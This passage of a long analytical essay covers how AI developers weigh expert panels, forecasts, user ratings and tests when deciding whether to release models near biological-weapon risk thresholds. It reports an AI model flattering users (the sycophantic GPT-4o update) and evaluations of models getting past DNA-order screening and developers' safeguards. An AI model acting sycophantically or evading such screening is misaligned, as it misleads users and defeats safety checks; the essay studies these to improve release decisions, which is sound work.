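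An AI developer would also have to find suitable test questions. It could ask experts to predict a new model's scores on tests whose results they have not seen, or the results of unpublished uplift studies. But someone who predicts test scores well may be no better than others at judging whether a high-scoring model would let a novice build a weapon, and there are no attacks to check that judgment against. In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, Gaba recommends equal weights unless there is a very good reason to use different ones. That seems a sensible default here, with test questions used only to exclude experts who do very badly.

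### The expert who said 40%

In the example, the most worried expert's estimate of 40% could come from knowledge the others lack or from a mistake, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. She may have watched the model repair a failed laboratory procedure that her colleagues believe is beyond it. Or she may have estimated the chance that the model will cross the threshold by next year, when the question was about today.

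Asking for reasons can separate these cases if the reasons include something a colleague can check. The other experts can then read the record of the laboratory trial, or the facilitator can restate the question. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed 12 probabilities with written reasons. The researchers had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only one reviewer and three false estimates.

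Sometimes most of the panel is wrong. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play a panel of five experts and estimate the size of the ransom payments that victims of a cyberattack actually make. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In panels run on two different models, four of the five experts started from the product of these figures, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays. An expert who had read the question correctly would have looked like an outlier. The mistake was visible in the experts' written reasons, and clearer wording of the question largely removed it.

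Taking the mean or median of a large panel's estimates can hide a well-founded warning. If 15 experts say 1% and one says 40%, the mean is 3.4% and the median 1%. Even if the dissenter said 99%, the mean would be only 7.1%, and the developer in the example would release the model. Adding people who haven't seen the crucial evidence further reduces the warning's effect on the mean.

Letting any one expert block a release would be just as unwise. Suppose each expert independently has a 5% chance of giving a high answer by mistake. A panel of five then has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and a panel of 16 has a 56% chance. Developers would learn to keep their panels small or avoid inviting experts who are likely to worry.

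A better rule is to investigate any extreme answer briefly. The expert states what she saw, someone else checks it, and everyone answers again before the developer applies the rule it fixed at the start. If the laboratory record convinces the other four, their answers might rise to 20%, 20%, 25% and 30%, raising the mean to 27%. If she misread the question and changes her answer to 6%, the mean falls to 4.8%. If nobody can check her claim in time, the 40% stays in and the mean remains above the action point.

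The developer should question the expert who said 1% just as closely, unlike Anthropic in its February 2026 survey.

The developer should also publish the individual answers. If all five experts in the example had said 11.6%, the mean would be the same, but further discussion would probably change little. Because their answers actually ranged from 1% to 40%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a few days of checking might show who. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that disagreement between risk models can reveal which assumptions matter most. It adds that decisions about thresholds may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates. As with experts' own answers, it is better to build that caution into the action point than into the rule.

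### Why sixteen colleagues may count as two

Averaging works because one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. If each expert's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of m independent experts would have variance v / m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

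m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

As the number of colleagues (n) grows, the number of independent experts they are worth (m) approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of colleagues is worth more than two independent experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

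Correlations this high do occur. Kallen and Cooke measured an average of about 0.55 among the eight nuclear experts and 0.32 among five property investment managers. By the formula, the nuclear experts were worth about 1.6 independent experts and the managers about 2.2. These figures are rough because Kallen and Cooke recorded only whether each guess was too high or too low. They could reject independence in about half of their 28 panels. The other panels tended to have fewer test questions, so some of those experts may have been correlated too.

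If the errors of the 16 staff in Anthropic's survey had a correlation of 0.5, the survey provided about as much information as two independent opinions. The true correlation is unknown, and a developer can't infer it from agreement alone, because people also agree when the evidence is clear. To estimate the correlation, a developer needs questions with known answers.

Correcting for correlation with a more elaborate formula is risky. Kallen and Cooke tried one on the nuclear panel, where it scored 0.003 overall, compared with 0.13 for equal weights. On the property panel it did about as well as equal weights. Changing who is on the panel is more reliable. Suppose a developer replaces eight of 16 colleagues with outsiders, and the correlation is 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between them. The panel is then equivalent to 3.0 independent experts, up from 1.9.

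### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow. Murray and colleagues found that one cyber risk model took up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare mix of skills. In 2025 and 2026, researchers therefore tried using language models as simulated experts. They gave a language model several roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, collected an estimate and reasons from each role, and combined the answers. Murray and colleagues used five roles and took the arithmetic mean of the estimates.

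Simulated experts' average estimates are often close to human ones. For a ransomware scenario, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' results. On three such sets, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas predicting the average of the other results would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

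These results may not carry over to a new frontier model. The panels did well only when they knew which agents they were judging. When the names of the agents and tasks were removed, their predictions on two of the three sets tended to be higher for the weaker agents. On one set, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the normal situation for a developer about to release its most capable model.

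Agreement with human experts is also limited evidence of accuracy, because human panels disagree with each other. In one study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with an AI model's help. They differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was 5 points from one of them, so it must have been at least 11 points from the other.

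The simulated experts also lacked some of the humans' knowledge. They were told to assume that the AI model could solve a particular hacking puzzle, and to judge its ability from that. One puzzle had taken human competitors a long time, but the human experts noticed that it was easier than that time suggested. The human experts put the chance of success at 30% to 39%, while the simulated experts put it at 51% to 61%.

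Simulated experts are less reliable at judging their own uncertainty. On the hacking tasks, their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. Giving one model five roles also does not produce five separate opinions. On the ransomware questions, first answers differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model, compared with 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the panel saw a summary of its answers, the gap shrank to 0.5 points between roles but only to 4.4 between models.

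Models from different companies often make the same errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Weighting the models by accuracy barely helped. Comparable groups of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges.

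The same problem appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In forecasting, Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Spiro measured each error against the outcome. Two forecasters who rightly gave an event a 30% chance would appear to have made the same large error if it occurred.

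Most of these studies used models that are now a year or more old. Newer models may give better estimates, but those estimates may not be more independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors.

Another problem is that a developer would be using AI models to judge the danger of AI models. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, warn that a model's blind spots may then affect both the system being assessed and the assessment itself. They also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when both are equally accurate.

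Simulated experts are still useful for finding ambiguous questions before a human panel meets, since they can answer overnight and anyone can read their reasons. If a developer includes their estimates in the final figure, it should count each model once, however many roles it plays. Suppose one model plays five roles and estimates 3% in each. Counting it as five more experts alongside the five humans would lower the mean from 11.6% to 7.3%, and the developer would release the model under review. Counting it once would lower the mean to 10.2%, and the developer would still hold the model under review back.

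## How well experts and crowds have judged AI

A developer that gives one expert more weight than another needs some evidence that the first expert's judgment is better. Hardly anyone has kept a record of how accurate experts' judgments have been in release decisions. But researchers have checked people's answers to related questions, such as how fast AI will improve, how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory, and how much time AI saves at work.

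The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on many questions. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored about 0.1 on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026).

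The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. Suppose an expert thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If she reports a probability of q, her expected score is 0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.8 × q², which is lowest when q is 0.2. Reporting 40% to be cautious would worsen her expected score from 0.16 to 0.20.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be settled. Four of them concerned AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters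 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3% for an event that then happens scores 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. They were also too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Individual forecasters easily beat members of the public, but they didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

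Later panels also underestimated AI. In late 2025, the institute's monthly panel predicted how AI would score on a set of hard programming problems (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The median expert expected AI to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

The broadest comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, in which the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) looked back in October 2026 over 18 months of forecasts. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

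| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
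| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: around 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

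Todd blames many of the errors in Todd's early forecasts on assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again, and on treating a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. The rise from 2% to 4% is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd reports better forecasts after correcting both mistakes.

The evidence on company leaders is weaker. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three missed predictions by company leaders for 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Leaders also tend to make predictions without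 probabilities, so it's hard to score them on the same scale as superforecasters.

Forecasters were better at predicting the effects of AI. Most expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. People can therefore underestimate a model's capabilities without underestimating its effects.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Biological risk involves both kinds of question. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the institute, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities.

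The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. But the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

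The participants had probably misjudged existing models as well as future ones. SecureBio, which helped create the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that models had begun to surpass experts about a year before it published its results. A developer that used the experts' headline figure of 0.3% would have relied on a mistaken belief about what models could do. By the experts' own reasoning, the right figure was up to five times higher.

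The experts also thought safeguards would matter a great deal. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

A later study found an error in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results were in, to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

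| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the most about the work. They greatly overestimated how well novices would do, even without AI, perhaps because they find the tasks routine themselves. But the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions.

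The trial was also small. The percentages correspond to about four successes among roughly 77 people in the AI group and about five in the other group, so the true success rate with AI could be as high as 13%. The trial therefore contradicts the forecast of 27%, but it can't rule out that the models doubled the novices' chances. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The two studies suggest that people underestimated how well models would answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much models would help someone do that work. If a developer had assumed that experts always underestimate models and adjusted for it, the forecasts of test scores would have improved but the forecasts of the trial would have become worse.

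### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many ordinary questions. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

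Forecasting accuracy depends on which bots are used. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot. So a developer can't expect an untested bot to forecast as well as a top human.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The Metaculus comparison is more convincing because the people and the bots answered the same new questions.

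Even a very good AI forecaster may do poorly on the questions that matter for a release. Both AI and human forecasters gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem, so AI forecasters seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Release decisions depend on such questions, because the developer wants to know how much the release would change the chance of an attack.

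### Judging the help people already get from AI

People can also be wrong about what AI is doing for them now. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Random assignment then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

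The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts expected a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after using the tools for months and finishing the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date because it came from early-2025 tools such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a second experiment that began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why these estimates are unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants left some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason.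 METR (2026) therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

To avoid this problem, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, speeding up an AI training script, and randomly assigned them one of two models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Because both groups had AI, this pilot measures the gain from a newer model, not the gain over working without AI.

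It is less clear whether people still misjudge AI's effect on their own work. METR knew of no study besides the 2025 trial that had measured both the real speed-up and the same people's beliefs about it, so the evidence for a 39-percentage-point gap comes from 16 people using old tools. That is a good reason to check staff estimates like those in Anthropic's surveys, but the evidence is too limited to justify subtracting a fixed amount from them.

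METR's 2026 survey of technical workers gives further reasons for doubt. The median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the programmers in the trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public results for two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect.

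A firm can also lose part of the gain when work passes from one person to the next. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI agents made coding more productive, but colleagues then had to spend longer reviewing the code. Output rose by less than coding productivity did.

### How far a good record carries over

All these scores come from questions that were eventually answered. The estimates behind a catastrophic risk threshold usually can't be checked that way. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 97% under the first estimate and 86% under the second, so a decade without one wouldn't show with any confidence which estimate was better.

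The Brier score also barely separates good forecasts from bad ones when probabilities are very small. If an event has a 1% chance, someone who says 0.1% will score only about 0.00008 worse on average than someone who says 1%. The choice between those two forecasts would decide the release for a developer whose limit is 0.5%.

People who did well on short-term questions have so far not agreed about the long-term ones. In the institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-term risks. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median chance of 0.18% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold range. A developer relying only on these 15 people would still have had to choose between very different levels of risk.

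Company insiders have used unreleased models and know what the company plans to train next, which may be why Todd found company leaders' forecasts fairly accurate. But a chief executive who is raising money benefits from predicting rapid progress, and from a low estimate when the question is whether a model needs expensive safeguards. A good record on the speed of progress is therefore weak evidence of good judgment about the company's own thresholds. It would be more useful to score insiders on questions where bad news would hurt the company, such as how often outsiders will get past its safeguards.

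### Building a record before each release

A developer can build a more relevant record from its own tests. Before it runs them, it asks each expert for the probability of particular results, and an outside organisation stores the answers. Once the results are in, it scores everyone. Here is an invented example with two experts:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model score above 80% on a new virology test? | 60% | 90% | Yes |
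| Will novices with the model do at least twice as well as novices with only internet search? | 20% | 70% | No |
| Will outside testers get past the safeguards within a week? | 70% | 40% | Yes |
| Will the model flatter users more than the previous version? | 10% | 20% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.075 | 0.225 | |

Expert B predicted the test score better than Expert A but did much worse on the trial with novices and on the safeguards. If the release decision depends mainly on whether novices could make a weapon, A's record is more relevant. But four questions are far too few to show that A is the better judge.

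Suppose A's long-run average is 0.15 and B's is 0.20, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.25. The developer would need about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 questions per release and four releases a year, collecting them would take two and a half years. Until then, it would be unwise to base precise performance weights on the scores.

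Errors that the whole panel shares show up sooner. Suppose the panel predicts 20 test scores and 16 of them come in above its median forecast. If the panel had no bias and the results were independent, the chance of 16 or more would be only 0.6%. Results for a single model tend to be high or low together, so the developer should spread the questions over several models before concluding that the panel is biased. It should also keep separate records for test scores, trials with people and attacks on safeguards, since the biology studies found opposite errors for different kinds of question.

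The developer should score a simple trend line's predictions alongside the experts'. If the experts can't predict test scores better than the trend line does, their time is better spent on questions that have no trend to extend. The developer can also add AI forecasters, but should score them only on results that don't exist yet. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, warns against testing them on past events, because a model may already have learned the outcome and can't reliably forecast without using it.

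A developer can't score experts' judgments of how likely a test result makes a catastrophe, but it can ask for those judgments in advance. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the laboratory trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a later trial finds such a difference and an expert still says 0.3%, the developer can show the expert their earlier answer and ask what has changed.

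## Combining the three kinds of evidence

Test scores, user ratings and expert opinions come in different units, so a developer can't average them as it would average several experts' probability estimates. It needs a decision rule that covers conflicts, such as when test scores and user ratings are good but two experts are worried. The simplest rules treat each kind of evidence as a vote.

### Counting votes

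Suppose each of the three kinds of evidence produces a signal that flags or clears a model. Each signal flags 60% of models over the threshold and 10% of the rest, and their errors are independent.

| Hold the model if | Risky models held | Safe models held by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal flags it | 94% | 27% |
| At least two signals flag it | 65% | 3% |
| All three signals flag it | 22% | 0.1% |

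Under the "any" rule, a risky model is released only if all three signals miss it, and the probability of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%. A safe model avoids a delay only if none of the three signals flags it, and the probability of that is 0.9³, or 73%. The majority rule holds a risky model if at least two signals flag it. The probability is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 for exactly two signals and 0.6³ for all three, which adds up to 65%.

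If a company promises to act only when all its evidence agrees, "act" could mean either releasing a model or holding it back. If all three signals must clear a model before release, any one of them can block it, and the company would hold 94% of risky models. If all three must flag a model before the company holds it, the company would hold only 22%. Adding a fourth signal of the same quality would raise the first figure to 97% but lower the second to 13%.

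The best rule depends on how common risky models are and how much each mistake costs. If 50 of every 1,000 models are over the threshold, the rules produce these mistakes:

| Rule | Risky models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3 | 257 |
| Majority | 18 | 27 |
| All | 39 | 1 |

Switching from the majority rule to the "any" rule prevents about 14 wrong releases but causes 231 needless delays. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong release is more than 16 times as bad as a needless delay.

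### The action point

A developer that works with probabilities can take these costs into account directly. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, D the cost of a needless delay and H the cost of the harm from a wrong release (C and L in the earlier examples). Releasing the model has an expected loss of p × H and holding it one of (1 − p) × D, so the developer should hold the model if

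p > D / (D + H)

This limit, called the action point, is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and it falls as the harm grows relative to the delay.

The developer calculates p by Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior, the probability it gave to the model being risky before seeing the evidence, and converts it to odds. A prior of 5%, for example, becomes odds of 1 to 19. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. In the example, a flag is six times as likely for a risky model as for a safe one (60% / 10%), so its likelihood ratio is 6. A clear result has a ratio of 40% / 90%, or about 0.44.

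| Signals that flag the model | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that it is over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 16 | 46% |
| 3 | 216 | 92% |

A developer with an action point of 1% should therefore hold the model after a single flag. At 10% it should wait for two flags, and at 50% it should wait for three. When the signals are equally good and independent, each voting rule matches Bayesian updating for a particular range of ratios between the harm of a wrong release and the harm of a needless delay. The majority rule is right only if that ratio is between about 1.2 and 16. Few people would accept such a low ratio for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

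### Weighted scores

Real signals differ in quality, and many companies handle this with a weighted score. Suppose automated tests count for 50%, user ratings for 30% and expert opinion for 20%, and a model needs 70 points out of 100. An update that gets 90 from the tests, 85 from users and 40 from experts scores 78.5 and passes. It would still have passed, with 70.5, if the experts had given it zero.

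Giving the experts more weight would fix this case but could cause trouble in another, such as a fault that only a large user trial would reveal. Both problems arise because the weights stay the same whatever the fault. High user ratings can offset an expert's warning even if they contain no information about what worried the expert.

A weighted score works well if the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios, because adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Evidence that has no bearing on the fault has a ratio of 1, so it adds zero points however good the result looks.

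### A case like the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update had good test scores, good user ratings and uneasy expert testers. Suppose the developer of a similar update starts with a 5% chance that it is seriously sycophantic. All the numbers here are invented:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the update is sycophantic | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good scores in automated tests | 88% | 90% | 0.98 |
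| Good user ratings | 82% | 80% | 1.03 |
| A warning from expert testers | 60% | 15% | 4 |

The tests don't measure sycophancy, so a sycophantic update does about as well on them as any other. It might even get slightly better user ratings, because people like some flattery. The two results leave the probability at 5%. The testers' warning multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:19 to 4:19, which raises the probability to about 17%. If the testers had been happy instead, the probability would have fallen to about 2.4%.

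With an action point of 10%, the developer should hold the update. A trial with a hundred times as many users would not change this, because good ratings would still have a ratio close to 1.

The decision depends on the ratio of 4. If testers often feel uneasy about harmless changes of style, the right ratio might be 2, which gives a probability of 9.5% and a release. The decision changes at a ratio of about 2.1. A developer can estimate the ratio by recording every vague warning and later checking how many of those updates had a fault.

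It can also look for better evidence before it decides. Suppose a quick test in which the model comments on 50 bad plans would flag 90% of sycophantic updates and 10% of others. A flag would raise the probability that the update is sycophantic from 17% to 66%, and no flag would lower it to 2.3%, so either result would be enough to make the decision.

### What a clear result is worth

A clear result is reassuring only if the check would probably have flagged the fault. If a check flags a share s of faulty models and a share f of sound ones, the likelihood ratio of a clear result is (1 − s) / (1 − f). This table assumes that f is 10% and that the developer starts with a 5% chance of a fault:

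| Share of faulty models that the check flags | Likelihood ratio of a clear result | Chance of a fault after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.78 | 3.9% |
| 60% | 0.44 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.06% |

In the top row, the check flags faulty and sound models equally often, so its result gives no information about this fault, though it may be an excellent test of something else. To lower the probability of a fault from 5% to below an action point of 1%, a single check would have to flag at least 83% of faulty models.

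A developer should weight user trials, expert panels and automated tests by how likely each was to reveal the particular fault, rather than rank them in a fixed order of importance, because the same check can be good at revealing one fault and poor at revealing another. A user trial with a million people will probably reveal that a model is rude, but it will reveal almost nothing about whether a trained biologist could use the model to design a weapon.

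OpenAI's August 2026 decision to trust user trials over simulated conversations about self-harm depends on the same question. Suppose the simulations had led OpenAI to believe that a real increase in harm was 50% likely, and the trials had a 30% chance of detecting one. Finding no increase in the trials would have lowered that probability only to 44%. If the trials had a 90% chance of detecting an increase, the same finding would have lowered the probability to 10%.

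A developer can measure how well a test detects a fault by running it on models known to have that fault. To check a test for sycophancy, the developer can instruct a copy of the model to flatter users, or keep an old version that did, and see whether the test detects it. If a test finds no problem with the sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o, its results should not count as evidence that a new model is free of sycophancy.

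### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once we know whether the model is risky. Two independent experts who each warn of a fault with a ratio of 4 would together raise a 5% probability to 46%. But if the second expert has only read the first one's notes, the second warning adds nothing, and the probability stays at 17%, where the first warning put it. If the second expert has tried the model but been influenced by the notes, the probability is between 17% and 46%.

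This has a large effect on the three-signal example. Suppose that in half of all cases the three signals share a cause, such as a poor test setup, and all give the same result, and that in the other half they are independent. Each signal alone still flags 60% of risky models and 10% of safe ones.

| Signals that flag the model | Chance that it is over the threshold, if the signals are independent | Chance, if they agree automatically half the time |
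|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| All three | 92% | 30% |

Three flags now have a combined likelihood ratio of about 8 instead of 216, barely more than the 6 for a single flag. A set of clear results is also less reassuring. With an action point of 1%, a developer that wrongly assumed independence would release a model it should hold.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network as the remedy. This is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. If a poor test setup can lower both the automated scores and the experts' ratings, the setup gets its own node with arrows to both. The calculation then treats two low results as partly the same evidence. Someone still has to supply the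 probabilities, which are usually guesses when nobody has run the checks on models with known faults.

### A written argument

Developers mostly use written arguments to make decisions about catastrophic risks. In a safety case, for example, a developer sets out claims and evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. A written argument can include things that a score can't, such as why a particular test result is misleading. Outsiders can also examine and dispute each step.

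When an argument depends on five independent claims all being true, a developer that is 95% sure of each should be only 77% sure of the conclusion. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, it would have to be 99.8% sure of each claim. Murray and colleagues point out this difficulty and add that simple ways of combining the claims often rely on the doubtful assumption that they are independent.

An argument also makes it easy to settle on a conclusion and then find reasons for it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes how this can happen without bad faith. A developer can conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold for developing new weapons by pointing to just one missing or uncertain part of the process, but showing that it has crossed the threshold takes evidence about almost the whole process, which would be unethical to gather by carrying the process out.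 The available evidence can always seem suggestive but insufficient, so the conclusion is biased towards "not crossed".

A definition that requires a model to supply every part of the process thus works much like the "all" rule. It produces few false alarms, but the developer may recognise a dangerous model late.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It released the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic already treated its recent models as over the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, so the remaining question was whether this model crossed the upper threshold, which covers models that can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons.

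Anthropic had set "notable" marks for its automated tests in advance, and the model passed most of them:

| Automated test | "Notable" mark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | Success with all 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
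| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people; a higher mark for beating the best of them | Passed the lower mark |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

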